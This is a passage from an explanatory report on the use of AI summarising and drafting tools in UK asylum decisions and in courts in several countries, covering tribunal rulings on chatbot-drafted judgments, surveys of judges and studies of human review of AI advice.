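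The comparison with other internal tools is unconvincing. Caseworkers need not share their private notes, but those notes record what they themselves noticed in the evidence. A machine summary is an account the caseworker did not write, and the claimant has no chance to answer it before the caseworker receives it. The claimant is also best able to check it. Mariam can already obtain the transcript and recording of her interview. If she also received the summary in a language she reads, she could find the missing visit in minutes.

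Mariam also cannot use her right to correct personal data, because she does not know that the summary of her account exists. The barristers argue that the Home Office breaches data protection law if the tool summarises someone's account inaccurately, or if the department prevents that person from correcting errors by denying them access to the summary.

The barristers' opinion is weaker on equality. Public bodies must give due regard to eliminating discrimination, and the barristers were not satisfied that the Home Office had done so, because it had not published an equality assessment. But the department had completed one for each tool and considered that they showed compliance. Those assessments might be adequate, but outsiders cannot tell without seeing them. The pilot does little to show that the tools don't discriminate, since the Home Office compared outcomes between the two groups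 for only the most common nationality and admitted that the numbers were too small to test other characteristics.

Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) argues that models trained mostly on English-language and Western sources may misinterpret interviews with people whose first language is not English. This is a reason to test for differences between nationalities, because an average failure rate would not show whether the tool summarises accounts from some countries less accurately than others.

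The Home Office has also been slow to publish other records. In *Asylum*, a written answer of 20 April, Tapp (2026) could not confirm whether the department would publish its data protection assessments, and Open Rights Group has since obtained only redacted versions. The Home Office has not released the prompt, which contains the model's instructions on what to include in a summary. The tools are also missing from the government's public register of algorithms, although the courts service and the prosecution service have registered their own summarising tools. The Home Office says it is completing its records retrospectively.

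Alsherif and Deen report that the Home Office acknowledged that it had not followed the principles of the AI Playbook, the government's guidance for departments, and referred to the pilots when explaining why. The government published the Playbook in February 2025, after the pilots but before either tool reached all caseworkers. It is not a statute, but the barristers think courts will take it into account when deciding what fairness requires.

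Context reports that in 2020, after a court challenge by campaigners, the Home Office scrapped a tool that assigned risk scores to visa applicants.

### What the borders inspector found

The Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration examines the Home Office's work and reports to the Home Secretary. Tuckett published the inspection in June 2026, but it took place between June and December 2025, before the summarising tool was in general use. It was mainly about the quality of asylum decisions, and its findings on AI fill a single paragraph.

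Inspectors found that the search tool's effectiveness and reliability "were varied". They also found evidence that staff had improperly used ChatGPT and Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot, in interviews and decision letters. The Home Office does not permit Copilot for either purpose. Managers said they had dealt with these instances. They blamed the patchy awareness of the search tool on Copilot's introduction at about the same time.

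In the inspector's survey, which closed in August 2025, 95 of 252 caseworkers said they had used the search tool, six the summarising tool, and 38 some other AI tool in interviews or decisions. The published results do not identify these other tools, so some may have been software that the department allows. Of the 138 caseworkers who gave a view on accuracy, about half agreed that the tools they had used were accurate and relevant, and 15 per cent disagreed. Of those who gave a view on productivity, 40 per cent thought the tools had made them more productive and 28 per cent thought they had not.

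Errors from unapproved chatbots may already have reached the tribunal. Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026) describes a July case in which a judge accused the Home Office of citing an "AI hallucinated" document when it refused asylum to a Moroccan woman and her child. The article does not establish whether either official tool was involved.

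Tuckett's wider findings matter more for judging the tools because they describe the people who are supposed to check the summaries. In the year to May 2025, 42 per cent of caseworkers left, typically after about 11 months in the job. Among those surveyed, 44 per cent had received no mentoring, and 84 per cent thought senior managers prioritised quantity over quality. Inexperienced caseworkers with targets to meet have the most to gain from summaries, but they are probably also the least likely to be able to notice what is missing.

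Conditions like these also weaken the case for keeping the old process. Inspectors found many unsatisfactory decisions from before caseworkers had the summaries. In the 12 months to October 2025, reviewers rated 6 per cent of sampled decisions as probably having the wrong outcome or as containing a serious error, such as one about safeguarding. In a separate check of 47 grants of asylum, 37 had too little evidence to support a decision. A good summary might help a tired caseworker notice more, but the pilot was too small to test this properly and covered only approved summaries.

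However, a summary cannot make up for a bad interview. In 2023 the Home Office introduced a standard two-hour interview, and more than three-quarters of caseworkers told the inspector that this was not enough time. Inspectors found cases in which the interviewer had asked claimants to limit their answers. Mariam mentioned the visit late in her interview. She might never have mentioned it to a hurried interviewer, and even a perfect summary of the transcript would then have left it out.

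Caseworkers also had little opportunity to learn from their mistakes. After the Home Office changed its case management system, it could no longer tell decision-making units how appeals against their asylum decisions had ended. The department expected to fix this by the end of 2025.

Open Rights Group has asked for a dedicated inspection of the tools. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of a WIRED article, by late October 2026 the inspector had asked the group for more information while choosing topics for the following year, but would not confirm whether AI was among them. The data protection regulator was separately investigating the Home Office's refusal to explain how staff use the tools and what training they receive.

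The Home Office says that it monitors the tools and will publish updated evaluations, which may have to cover a different model. WIRED reports that the tools use GPT-4 and that OpenAI will retire it in January. If the retirement includes the version that the department uses, the existing error rates will no longer apply to the tools, which could become better or worse without any change in the rules for caseworkers.

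### Copilot in the immigration tribunal

Copilot, which caseworkers may not use in asylum decisions, has official approval in the tribunal that hears appeals against them. Eastern Eye reports that immigration judges have had training on a restricted version. Judges can use it to prepare:

- an outline of the case and an index of each side's evidence;
- a summary of the evidence, with a timeline of events;
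- a list of the issues that the parties dispute, which the software can then insert into a template for the decision.

Judges may not use Copilot for analysis, and they remain solely responsible for their judgments. In a training video, Lord Justice Dingemans, the senior president of tribunals, said judges would arrive at hearings better prepared because the work had already been done. HM Courts and Tribunals Service described the technology more narrowly, saying the tool focuses on transcribing decisions that judges dictate and plays no part in analysing or balancing evidence. The service may have been referring to the separate transcription tool, since the training materials cover much more than dictation.

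In a judgment about lawyers who had misused AI, the Upper Tribunal observed that uploading confidential documents to an open tool such as ChatGPT puts them in the public domain, whereas a closed tool such as Copilot can summarise them without that risk (Mondaq's *Upper Tribunal Observes That Uploading Confidential Documents Into Open-source AI Tools Waives*). That protection matters a great deal to asylum seekers whose persecutors might be looking for them, but it does not ensure that the summary is complete.

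The same judgment dealt with invented cases in lawyers' documents. Lawyers who apply to the Upper Tribunal for judicial review must now confirm in a signed statement that every authority they cite exists and supports the point they cite it for. Lawyers can check this by looking up each case, but a judge could not so easily certify that a summary of several hundred pages of evidence omits nothing important.

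### Where organising evidence becomes analysis

Under the rule, judges may use Copilot to organise evidence but not to analyse it. This distinction is easy to apply to some tasks, such as indexing, because an index only has to list the documents and a judge can quickly check it against the bundle.

A timeline is harder because someone has to choose which events to include, and the Quebec guidelines leave that choice to the judge. If Mariam's timeline ended with her second release, it would suggest that nothing else happened before she fled.

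The list of disputed issues affects the outcome more directly. Suppose the Home Office refused Mariam's claim because the police had lost interest in her, and her lawyer replied with general evidence about the treatment of demonstrators without mentioning the visit. Software that compared the two sides' arguments would not list the visit as an issue, because nobody had argued about it. The list would then supply the headings for the decision, and the judge could answer every question under them without considering the visit, which mattered most.

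One way to test whether a task involves analysis is to ask whether somebody could do it without knowing the legal question. A clerk could index Mariam's documents without knowing refugee law. But to decide which events belong in her timeline, or which disagreements matter, the clerk would need to know that her claim depends on the danger she would face on return. By this test, the timeline and the list of issues are partly analysis. The tribunal's rule makes sense only if analysis means reaching conclusions about evidence that someone else has selected.

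Judges have always had some help with selection, since lawyers also write chronologies and lists of issues. But a lawyer's list comes from a known side and the opponent can object to it, whereas neither party can challenge a list that a judge generates privately. The tribunal could send the list to both parties before the hearing, which would give Mariam's lawyer another chance to notice that the visit was missing.

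Judges may also ask Copilot to check a finished decision for evidence or submissions that it failed to address. This is a promising use, because the judge has already reached a view and the software might find something she overlooked. Copilot has a reasonable chance of finding an omission if it compares the decision with the full transcript. But if it relies on a summary that it wrote earlier, it cannot find anything the summary left out, and the judge may be falsely reassured. Eastern Eye reports that judges can review decisions against "evidence and submission summaries", which could describe either comparison.

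An appeal is supposed to provide a second, independent review of the evidence. If the caseworker and the judge both start from a machine summary of the same interview, they could overlook the same fact, even though the judge does not work for the Home Office. The judicial guidance protects against this by requiring judges to read the underlying documents. Judges also hear appellants in person, but appellants may not think to repeat something they believe everyone has already read.

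### Adjudicators in place of judges

The Immigration and Asylum Bill could remove part of that protection, because it would transfer these appeals to the new authority, whose adjudicators might not be legally qualified. Women Against Rape's *LETTER to all women MPs*, which urges MPs to oppose the bill, gives its date as 30 June 2026.

The UN refugee agency, UNHCR, warned in August, in observations published by the Electronic Immigration Network, that good legal representation would become even more important if adjudicators were not lawyers. It was also concerned about clauses that would treat appellants as less credible if they missed deadlines or did not follow the authority's directions, and recommended that late evidence not automatically count against them.

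These clauses could be especially harsh on people who do not know that the Home Office used AI. Suppose Mariam's lawyer discovers shortly before the hearing that the refusal rested on an incomplete summary, and asks to submit a statement from Mariam's sister about the visit. The lawyer had no earlier reason to think the caseworker had missed it, but the adjudicator might treat the late statement as a sign that Mariam had made the visit up.

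The rules on AI might also change. Judges have a duty to read the underlying documents. Unless the new authority adopted that duty or a similar one, no such rule would prohibit an adjudicator from deciding an appeal from a machine summary alone.

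## Rulings on judges who used machine-written text, and surveys of how many do

Usually nothing in a judgment shows that the judge signed a machine-written draft. A few cases have come to light, mostly because someone noticed a mistake. The underlying problem is older than the software, since judges have long signed text written by one side's lawyers.

### When a judge copies from one of the parties

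In *Cojocaru v. British Columbia Women's Hospital* (2013), a claim over brain damage that a baby suffered at birth, the trial judge copied 321 of the 368 paragraphs of his reasons almost word for word from the winning side's submissions. The Supreme Court of Canada refused to set the judgment aside for that alone. It presumed that judges act with integrity, and asked whether a reasonable person who knew the circumstances would conclude that the judge had failed to consider the issues and decide them independently. It found that such a person would not, partly because the judge had rejected some of the winning side's arguments. The court still overturned much of the judgment for ordinary legal errors.

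The English Court of Appeal reached a similar result that year in *Crinion v IG Markets*. The trial judge had taken 94 per cent of his words from the winning lawyer's closing submissions, and the electronic file still listed that lawyer as its author. The appeal judges strongly disapproved but upheld the judgment because the trial judge's changes and additions showed that he had considered the other side's case.

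In *Anderson v. Bessemer City* (1985), the US Supreme Court criticised judges who adopt a party's draft findings wholesale, but held that the findings still count as the judge's own. The trial judge had announced his decision and main findings before asking the winner to write them up, and the loser had a chance to respond to the draft. In *Jefferson v. Upton* (2010), a Georgia death penalty case, the judge asked the state's lawyers to write his order without telling the defence, and signed it unchanged even though it described testimony from someone who had never testified. The Supreme Court sent the case back for a lower court to consider whether such findings deserved the usual deference.

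Copying is evidence, but not proof, that a judge did not consider the case. The courts also looked at whether the judge had decided before seeing the draft, whether he departed from it, and whether the losing party could answer it. Saenz, in *El Plagio de los jueces en las Sentencias*, asks instead whether a judge who copies a lawyer's brief commits plagiarism. That matters little to the losing party, whose complaint is that nobody weighed the other side's argument.

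These tests are harder to apply to a machine draft. The losing side in *Crinion* could compare the judgment with the submissions and count the copied words. A chatbot's answer normally stays in the judge's chatbot account, so the parties can't make that comparison.

### The phrase in the Esquel judgment

A judge in Esquel, a town in the Argentine province of Chubut, left part of a chatbot's answer in a criminal judgment. The appeal court's ruling, Cámara en lo Penal de Esquel's *Provincia del Chubut c/ P.R.A* (2025), describes the case. On 4 June 2025 the trial judge, Carlos Richeri, sitting alone, convicted a man of simple robbery and sentenced him to two and a half years in prison. He found that the man had broken a window to enter a flat in November 2023 and taken 2,000 pesos and 400 dollars.

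The prosecution relied mainly on footage from three nearby security cameras. A police officer who had watched it testified that he recognised the defendant and his grey Renault Clio. An expert compared the images with photographs of the defendant. He could not make a full technical comparison, but thought the man in the footage looked very like the defendant. The defence argued that many people in Esquel share the defendant's Mapuche ancestry and looks, and called three witnesses who said he had been working elsewhere.

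The defence also tried to have both pieces of evidence excluded. Its lawyer said he had never seen the official records of how the police obtained the film. He also objected that the expert's report bore a different date from the one he had been given for the examination, which had kept him from attending. The judge rejected both objections in point IV of his judgment. The line just before it read, in Spanish, "Here is point IV re-edited, without citations and ready to copy and paste".

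All three appeal judges concluded that a generative AI tool had produced at least part of point IV. They could not tell which tool, or what the judge had asked it to do. La Nación's *The judge in Esquel who used Chat to draft a sentence* (2025) presumed it was ChatGPT. The word "re-edited" suggests that the tool was revising an earlier version, which the judge might have written himself or obtained from the same tool just before.

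### Why the appeal judges annulled the conviction

Two months before the judgment, the province's highest court, the Superior Tribunal de Justicia del Chubut, issued its *Directivas para el uso ético y responsable de inteligencia artificial generativa* (2025). As the appeal judges describe them, these rules let judges use generative AI to help with drafting but require them to check everything it produces, protect personal data and make every decision themselves.

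Judge Carina Estefanía, who voted first, found that the trial judge had broken several of these rules. Point IV contained people's names, so he had apparently given them to the tool. He had also failed to check its text properly, since he signed a judgment with the chatbot's line still in it. He had not disclosed that he used AI, so neither the parties nor the appeal court could trace his reasoning. She thought it likely enough that he had delegated the decision, which would violate the defendant's right to a judge appointed in advance by law.

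Her point about disclosure has weaker support than the others. None of the directives she quoted expressly requires judges to declare that they used AI. She derived that duty from general principles of transparency and supervision, so a judge who had read only the directives could have missed it.

Judge Martín Zacchino was more cautious, pointing out that Chubut allows judges to use AI, so the stray line was not enough to annul the judgment. He considered whether an assistant had written it, but the original judge had no assistants and the neutral Spanish was typical of a chatbot. He was persuaded because nobody could now tell whether the tool had tidied the judge's reasoning or supplied it. The missing citations made this worse, because readers could not check where the arguments came from.

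Judge Hernán Dal Verme saw the same two possibilities. The trial judge might have wanted the tool to improve his prose and remove the citations so that the text looked like his own, or he might have let it make the decision. Dal Verme also asked whether the tool had information about the defendant's earlier convictions for property crimes, which could have biased its answer about the evidence. Because the origin of point IV was unknown, he treated it as equivalent to a bare assertion, on which Argentine judges may not base a conviction.

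The trial judge had announced his verdict aloud before writing his reasons, so both men then looked at the record of that hearing. If he had explained there why he rejected the two objections, that would have been good evidence that he decided them himself, much like the announcement in *Anderson*. But he had only mentioned that he dealt with them.

The defence had not complained about AI, but on 15 October 2025 the appeal court unanimously annulled the judgment and ordered a new trial before another judge. It declined to acquit the defendant or rule on the evidence. Zacchino explained that if the appeal court did so, it would be answering the objections for the first time, and the defendant would lose his right to have a second court review the answer. At the new trial, the prosecution could not play the film it had failed to play at the first, and any new sentence could not be longer than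 the old one.

Estefanía admitted that without the leftover line "we would never have discovered" the use of AI. The defence lawyer had read the judgment closely enough to appeal against it, and the prosecutors had defended it, but neither side seems to have mentioned the line.

### The reversal in March 2026

The prosecutors appealed. On 13 March 2026 the Superior Tribunal de Justicia del Chubut, in *Prov. del Chubut c/ Payalef, Raúl Amelio s/ recurso de queja*, revoked the annulment and cancelled the new trial. Its argument was:

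1. A court may annul a judgment only for a substantial violation of a constitutional guarantee or for concrete harm to a party.
2. An appeal court reviews the reasons that a judge gives, and has no power to examine how the judge arrived at them. Deliberation is secret, and judges need not list the materials they used.
3. Breaking the AI rules is a breach of duty, but it doesn't make a judgment void by itself.
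4. The appeal court had shown only that it could not reconstruct how the judge wrote point IV. This did not prove that a machine had replaced his judgment, or that the defendant had suffered harm.

The top court insisted that human control must be "real, critical" and exercised before the judge signs. It sent the case back to a different panel of the appeal court to decide the defence's original complaints, and made its view of AI binding on that panel.

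The second step matters most, because a court that examines only the stated reasons treats a judge who reasoned carefully the same as one who pasted in a plausible answer. Defenders of the ruling can reply that courts have always worked this way, and that otherwise parties could demand a judge's notes, searches and conversations after every unwelcome decision. Annulling a conviction also burdens victims and witnesses, who may have to testify again. Río Negro's *Listo para copiar y pegar*, an opinion article, stresses how serious annulment is, but also points out that the top court left open what should happen if AI really does influence a judge's reasoning.

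The requirement of concrete harm is hard for a defendant to meet. To show that the tool distorted the decision, he would need to know what the judge asked it and what it answered, and the top court held that the judge need not disclose either. He would therefore have no evidence of whether the judge used the tool only to correct grammar or let it decide the whole question.

Reviewing the written reasons can still do some good in this case. Whether the missing records make the film inadmissible is a legal question, and the new panel can decide whether point IV answers it properly, whoever wrote the answer. Review would work less well if the machine had written the passage on whether the three alibi witnesses were telling the truth, because an appeal court that had not heard them would depend much more on the trial judge having heard them with an open mind.

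Point IV also contains an apparent mistake of fact that played almost no part in either ruling. It refers to the film as evidence "presented and reproduced", but nobody had played the film at the trial. Zacchino noted this in a footnote. The tool may have added the words without the judge noticing, or he may have written them himself. Either way, the mistake is in the stated reasons, which the top court agreed an appeal court may review, and it concerns one of the defence's main complaints. It was probably a better ground for challenging the judgment than the chatbot's line, because it did not require guessing how the judge had worked.

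The appeal court had also asked the top court to consider disciplining the judge, and the reversal did not cancel that request. In November 2026, the provincial council that oversees judges shelved a separate complaint against him. Diario Jornada's *El Consejo de la Magistratura archivó la denuncia contra el juez Richeri* (2026) lists the accusations, which included selling litigation courses online and making improper remarks on social media. They did not include his use of AI, so the council's decision did not clear him on that point.

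### The Colombian judge who disclosed his questions

Colombia's Constitutional Court considered a different situation in ruling T-323 of 2024. A mother wanted a health insurer to exempt her autistic son from charges for his therapy. The appeal judge decided in the boy's favour and included in his judgment the questions he had put to ChatGPT 3.5 and its answers. *Copiar y pegar* (Giammalva Bonfigli, 2026) compares the case with Esquel.

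The Constitutional Court let the decision stand. It found that the judge had used the chatbot only after he had reached and justified his decision, so the tool had not replaced his reasoning. It held that a decision made without a human judge's own assessment would be invalid, and warned that ChatGPT can invent rulings and laws and is not a source of law. Judges who use such tools must therefore:

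- be open about what they used and for what;
- verify what the tool tells them;
- protect personal data;
- keep the reasoning and the decision for themselves.

The court also told the body that administers Colombia's courts to issue guidance.

The timing test is sensible and resembles the approach in *Anderson*. But the Constitutional Court could apply it only because the judge had disclosed so much. Even then, the order of passages in a judgment does not prove the order in which the judge thought of them. A less honest judge could consult the chatbot first, write his reasons around its answer, and add the conversation at the end as though it were an afterthought.

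In a later Colombian case, the timing of a draft judgment counted against the judge. El Cronista's *Corte Suprema pone freno a una escandalosa sentencia hecha con inteligencia artificial* describes a prosecution for sexual offences against a child under 14, in which the defence found the draft in the digital case file before the trial had finished. The draft, which showed signs of AI use, contained an assessment of the evidence against the defendant, a conviction and an 18-year prison sentence. The Supreme Court of Justice overruled a court in Cali and upheld the defendant's rights to due process and an impartial trial.

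The draft would have been alarming even if a person had written it. Judges may reasonably summarize the charges before closing arguments, but a conviction written by then suggests that the arguments no longer mattered. AI makes such a draft quicker to produce, and a judge who already has a complete text has a reason not to change their mind.

### Whether a clerk's draft is different

Giammalva Bonfigli raises a difficult objection to both the Esquel appeal court and the Colombian Constitutional Court. Clerks and assistants often draft judgments, and nobody seriously argues that this deprives a defendant of a lawful judge. If a judge may sign a clerk's draft, it is not obvious why the constitution should forbid signing one written by a machine.

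He considers three differences between a clerk and a chatbot. A clerk belongs to the court and can face discipline, while a chatbot is an outside product. A clerk has also read the file, and a judge is thought to supervise a clerk's work more closely than a chatbot's. He finds none of these differences decisive alone, since clerks also make mistakes and some judges sign their clerks' drafts unread. But he accepts that together they form a system that makes it possible to check whether the judge exercised control. He concludes that courts should build an equivalent system for AI and ask whether a judge's critical control can be verified.

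This is a better question than who typed the words, but two of his steps need correcting. He assumes that generative AI works without access to the case file. That is no longer generally true, since the tool that summarises asylum interviews starts from the transcript, so the difference in knowledge has narrowed. He also writes that, on the available evidence, the Esquel judge had not genuinely worked out the reasoning, but the appeal judges said they could not tell. Finally, he doesn't mention that a clerk can warn the judge when a result cannot be justified, a difference that Oldfather's work on judicial writing suggests.

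### False cases in American orders

The best-known American cases involve errors that anyone with a legal database could find. In July 2025 Julien Neals, a federal judge in New Jersey, withdrew an opinion in a lawsuit by investors in the drug company CorMedix. A defence lawyer had pointed out in a letter that the opinion attributed invented quotations to real cases and misstated how some of them had ended. Neals later told a Senate committee chairman that a law student working for him had used ChatGPT for research without permission. He had already forbidden this, but only orally, and he promised a written policy. Estefanía mentions his case in the Esquel ruling, but she had found no case in which a judge used an AI assistant to write the grounds of a decision.

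In Mississippi that month, the federal judge Henry Wingate temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programmes in education. His order named people who were not parties to the case and quoted words that did not appear in the law. Lawyers for the state asked him to explain, and he replaced the order. He later disclosed that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft the original, which had gone out before the usual checks. He then required a second clerk to review every draft, with printed copies of the cases it cited.

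In *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), a Georgia divorce case, the husband's lawyer drafted an order that relied on two nonexistent cases, and the trial judge signed it. The wife pointed out the fake cases on appeal, and the lawyer's reply cited more of them. The Georgia Court of Appeals set the order aside and fined the lawyer $2,500. The court suspected that AI had generated the fake citations but could not be certain.

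The Georgia case combines an older problem, judges' reliance on lawyers' drafts, with a new one, lawyers' reliance on chatbots. American judges often sign orders drafted by the winning side, assuming that the lawyer has at least looked up the law. If the lawyer relied on a chatbot and the judge didn't check, the order could reach the parties without anybody having read the cases it cites.

Argentine courts have seen the same errors. Perfil's *Cuando la IA dicta sentencia* reports that in 2026 an appeal court in Azul annulled a family court's decision because it rested on false citations. In a case in General Roca, the two sides cited 26 invented rulings between them. A lawyer in Rosario cited a non-existent precedent to the court that had supposedly decided it. The judges took this as a sign of good faith, reasoning that nobody would deliberately try to deceive a court about its own decisions.

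### What led courts to set a decision aside

False content, failure to disclose AI and delegated reasoning are three separate complaints, and courts have treated them very differently.

| Case | Main problem | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New Jersey | False quotations and case descriptions | Judge withdrew the opinion |
| Mississippi | Wrong parties and misquoted law | Judge replaced the order |
| Georgia | Invented cases in a lawyer's draft | Appeal court set the order aside |
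| Azul, Argentina | False citations | Appeal court annulled the decision |
| Cali, Colombia | Draft conviction before the trial ended | Supreme Court upheld the defendant's rights |
| Colombia, T-323 | Disclosed use of a chatbot after deciding | Decision stood |
| Esquel, appeal court | Undisclosed use; reasoning impossible to trace | Conviction annulled |
| Esquel, top court | The same | Annulment revoked |

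False content led to a correction every time. A court can establish that a cited case does not exist without asking what the judge was thinking, and the judge can hardly defend the citation. These rulings would have been the same if a careless human had invented the cases.

In the one case where a court annulled a judgment mainly because it could not trace the reasoning, a higher court restored the judgment. The Colombian judge who disclosed his chatbot use saw his decision stand, but he faced a review he could have avoided by saying nothing. A judge who cared only about being upheld might therefore check the citations, remove the chatbot's greeting from the text and not disclose its use. La Nueva's *La Corte consulta a jueces para saber cómo abordar el desafío* describes draft rules in Buenos Aires province that would change this by requiring courts to record in the case file when and how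 they used AI.

The complaint that a judge delegated the reasoning matters most to the argument for human judgment, and it is also the hardest to prove. Suppose software writes Daniel's entire sentencing judgment, cites real cases and gets his record right, but never mentions his mother. His lawyer could appeal because the judge overlooked her, but would have no evidence that this happened because the judge signed a draft written by software. Under the Chubut top court's approach, such evidence would make no difference.

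### Why case reports cannot show how often this happens

Reported cases are a poor guide to how well machine drafts work, because nobody knows how many such drafts judges have signed. Ten reported failures among 200 drafts would be a scandal, but ten among 100,000 might be a better record than human drafting.

The reported cases leave out two groups. In the first, the draft is sound and the judge checks it properly, so nobody has a reason to complain and the judgment looks like any other. In the second, the draft is bad but reads well, and the parties may blame the judge or miss the fault. The reported cases make AI look worse than it is if the first group is common, and better than it is if the second is. Counting more reported cases would not show which group is larger.

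The bad drafts that go unreported also differ in kind from the reported ones. Giammalva Bonfigli cites a database, kept by the researcher Damien Charlotin, of more than 850 cases of AI-fabricated citations in courts around the world. Most of these concern lawyers and litigants, not judges. An opponent can discover an invented case by searching for it, so such errors are fairly easy to catch. Somebody would have to know about the officers' visit to Mariam's sister and suspect the summary to discover that it left the visit out. Such omissions would probably never enter a database, even if they were far more common than invented cases.

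Better tools could make the record more misleading. If software stopped inventing cases but still omitted facts, reported failures would fall sharply, and courts might wrongly conclude that machine drafts had become safe.

### What surveys of judges add

Surveys can include judges whose use of AI never caused a visible problem. UNESCO's survey of people who work in justice systems, published in 2024, had 563 respondents in 96 countries. AI use was far more common than guidance on it: 44 per cent had used AI tools such as ChatGPT for their work, but only 9 per cent said their organisation had given them guidelines or training on AI. The respondents included prosecutors and lawyers as well as judges, and they were not a random sample, so the results cannot establish what share of the world's judges used AI.

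In 2026, researchers at Northwestern University reported a better-designed survey of American federal judges. They drew 502 judges at random, and 112 (22 per cent) answered. Just over 60 per cent of respondents used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, and about 22 per cent did so weekly or daily. Legal research was the most common use, at about 30 per cent, followed by reviewing documents at about 16 per cent, so drafting was presumably less common.

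The judges were sampled at random, but more than three-quarters of them did not reply, so those who did may not be representative. About 69 of the 112 who replied used AI. If none of the 390 who did not reply used it, the share of all sampled judges who did would be 14 per cent, and if all of them used it, the share would be 91 per cent. Neither extreme is likely, but judges interested in AI may have been more willing to reply, and those who use it against their court's advice had a reason not to.

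Even an accurate count of judges who use AI would not measure how many judgments contain machine-written text, because it would treat a judge who once asked a chatbot to explain a technical term the same as one who has a chatbot write every order. CEPEJ's count of countries whose courts use generative AI is even less informative, since one court would be enough for a country to count. The chat logs from the JudgeGPT trial in Pakistan are more useful because they recorded what judges asked for, but they did not record how much of the tool's text reached a judgment.

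Surveys also depend on judges knowing whether their staff use AI. Neals had told his staff not to use it for legal research. If he had been surveyed before the defence lawyer's letter arrived, he could have honestly answered that his chambers did not use it.

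## What effective oversight of a draft requires

An oral ban did not stop a law student in Judge Neals's chambers from using ChatGPT. A rule that a person must check every machine draft could fail just as easily unless it specifies what the checker does, in what order, and how others would notice a failed check. The proposed safeguards address different failures, and researchers have tested only some of the safeguards, mostly on lay people who saw risk scores.

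### Deciding before seeing the draft

One protection against anchoring is to reach a provisional view before opening the draft. Daniel's judge would read the file, write down the sentence she has in mind and the facts that matter most, and only then look at the software's draft sentence of 14 months. Mariam's caseworker could write a short note straight after the interview. If the draft differed from the note, the caseworker would have a reason to go back to the transcript.

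Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, ran two experiments to test whether it matters if people see an AI's advice before or after making their own judgment. In the first, 150 lay people in Spain judged three criminal cases, each with seven witness statements that pointed towards guilt or innocence. About half saw the verdict of a supposed AI before giving their own, and the rest gave their own first. The researchers made the AI's verdict right in the first two cases and wrong in the third. Across the two experiments, wrong advice made people's judgments less accurate, especially when they saw it before judging.

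Part of that result follows from the design, since advice cannot mislead people who have not seen it. A harder test is whether people keep a correct judgment after seeing wrong advice. Agudo and colleagues cite an experiment on judging the carbohydrates in meals, in which people who answered before seeing wrong advice resisted it better than those who saw it first, though not completely. Participants in Grgić-Hlača and colleagues' study also answered first, and they still seem to have lost about a fifth of their correct answers where the program was wrong.

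There is fair evidence that deciding first weakens anchoring, but no evidence that it removes it. These studies also used verdicts and scores, and a well-argued draft might change a provisional view more easily than those would. A judge who must read the documents anyway loses only a few minutes by deciding first, but a caseworker who has to study the transcript first loses most of the time that the summary was meant to save.

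### Giving advice only when it is likely to help

Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, withheld advice from people who seemed not to need it. In data from an earlier experiment on pretrial release, they found that 66 per cent of people's first predictions were at least as accurate as the algorithm's. When a person's first prediction was more accurate than the algorithm's, seeing the algorithm's prediction led them to a less accurate one in about a third of cases.

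Their system works as follows:

1. The participant reads a defendant's profile and predicts the risk that the person will violate the terms of release.
2. A risk tool makes its own prediction, which the participant cannot yet see.
3. A second program estimates whether the tool's prediction is likely to be the more accurate of the two. Noti and Chen trained it on 6,250 earlier human predictions.
4. If so, the participant sees the tool's prediction and may revise. If not, the first prediction stands.

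In the test, 1,096 online workers each assessed 50 defendants. The score in the table is 1 minus the average gap between the prediction and what happened, so higher is better. The tool alone scored about 0.60.

| | No advice | Advice every time | Advice when likely to help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.560 | 0.578 | 0.622 |
| Compliant defendants rated high risk | 53% | 38% | 23% |
| Violators rated low risk | 36% | 42% | 51% |

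Selective advice gave the best average results, but it also led people to miss more of the defendants who went on to violate their terms. Whether a court should use it depends on whether the court considers missing a violation worse than wrongly predicting one.

People also followed advice much more closely when it was rare. On average they moved 81 per cent of the way towards the tool's prediction, compared with 32 per cent when they saw advice every time. Noti and Chen call this a scarcity effect, though they accept that their design cannot isolate the cause. Following advice closely helps when the advice is right, but it leaves people less protected when the advice is wrong, and the second program chose correctly between giving and withholding advice only 74 per cent of the time.

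The tool never predicted a risk of zero. People without advice did so in 10.5 per cent of their predictions, and were more accurate than usual when they did. People who saw the tool's advice every time almost stopped predicting zero, even in the initial predictions they made before seeing it. Constant advice may therefore weaken the independent view that a judge is supposed to form before reading the draft.

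The method is not easy to apply to drafts. The second program learned from cases with known outcomes, and no such record exists for Mariam's credibility or the right length of Daniel's sentence. A modest version might still work, in which software waits until the caseworker has written her reasons and then flags passages in the transcript that they do not address. This would not require knowing the right outcome, but none of these studies tested it, and a caseworker might take the absence of flags as approval.

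### Judge Schlegel's drafting method

Scott Schlegel, a judge on Louisiana's Fifth Circuit Court of Appeal, has published a method that puts the human view first. He also helped write *Navigating AI in the Judiciary* (Dixon, Goddard and colleagues, 2025), a set of guidelines for American judges. Schlegel (2025), in *AI in Chambers*, divides the work into ten phases. The first eight deal with a single case:

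1. The judge's chambers read the briefs and the record, do some research and settle the direction of the analysis, all without AI.
2. The software writes a neutral memo on the facts and arguments, with no conclusions.
3. The chambers test its grasp of the case, for example by asking for the best argument on each side, or which facts one party stresses and the other ignores.
4. They record its mistakes.
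5. Once the court has taken a position, the software drafts a ruling from the reasons that the judge supplies.
6. They revise the style.
7. The software looks for doubtful citations and overstatements.
8. A person checks the citations and compares every factual statement with the record.

In the last two phases, the chambers review time, quality and recurring errors each month, and keep a library of prompts that worked.

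The fifth phase partly answers Oldfather's worry that a ready draft spares the judge the reasoning, because the judge has to give reasons before the software writes anything. But the sample prompt leaves only a blank for the reasons, and a judge could fill it with half a line. The software would then expand that into several smooth paragraphs, and the judge might never discover that the result "won't write".

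The eighth phase is good at catching invented facts, and it requires someone to confirm that the draft deals with every mistake the appellant says the lower court made. It includes no check for facts that the draft left out and neither side mentioned, so catching these omissions depends on how carefully somebody read the record at the start.

Schlegel offers the method as a starting point and does not measure how well it works. He recommends it mainly for rulings made while a case is in progress, and warns that some commercial tools may struggle with large or complex records. He accepts the use of commercial chatbots on public court filings, with certain privacy settings. An asylum appeal with several hundred pages of confidential evidence falls outside these limits on both size and confidentiality.

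### Linking each statement to the record

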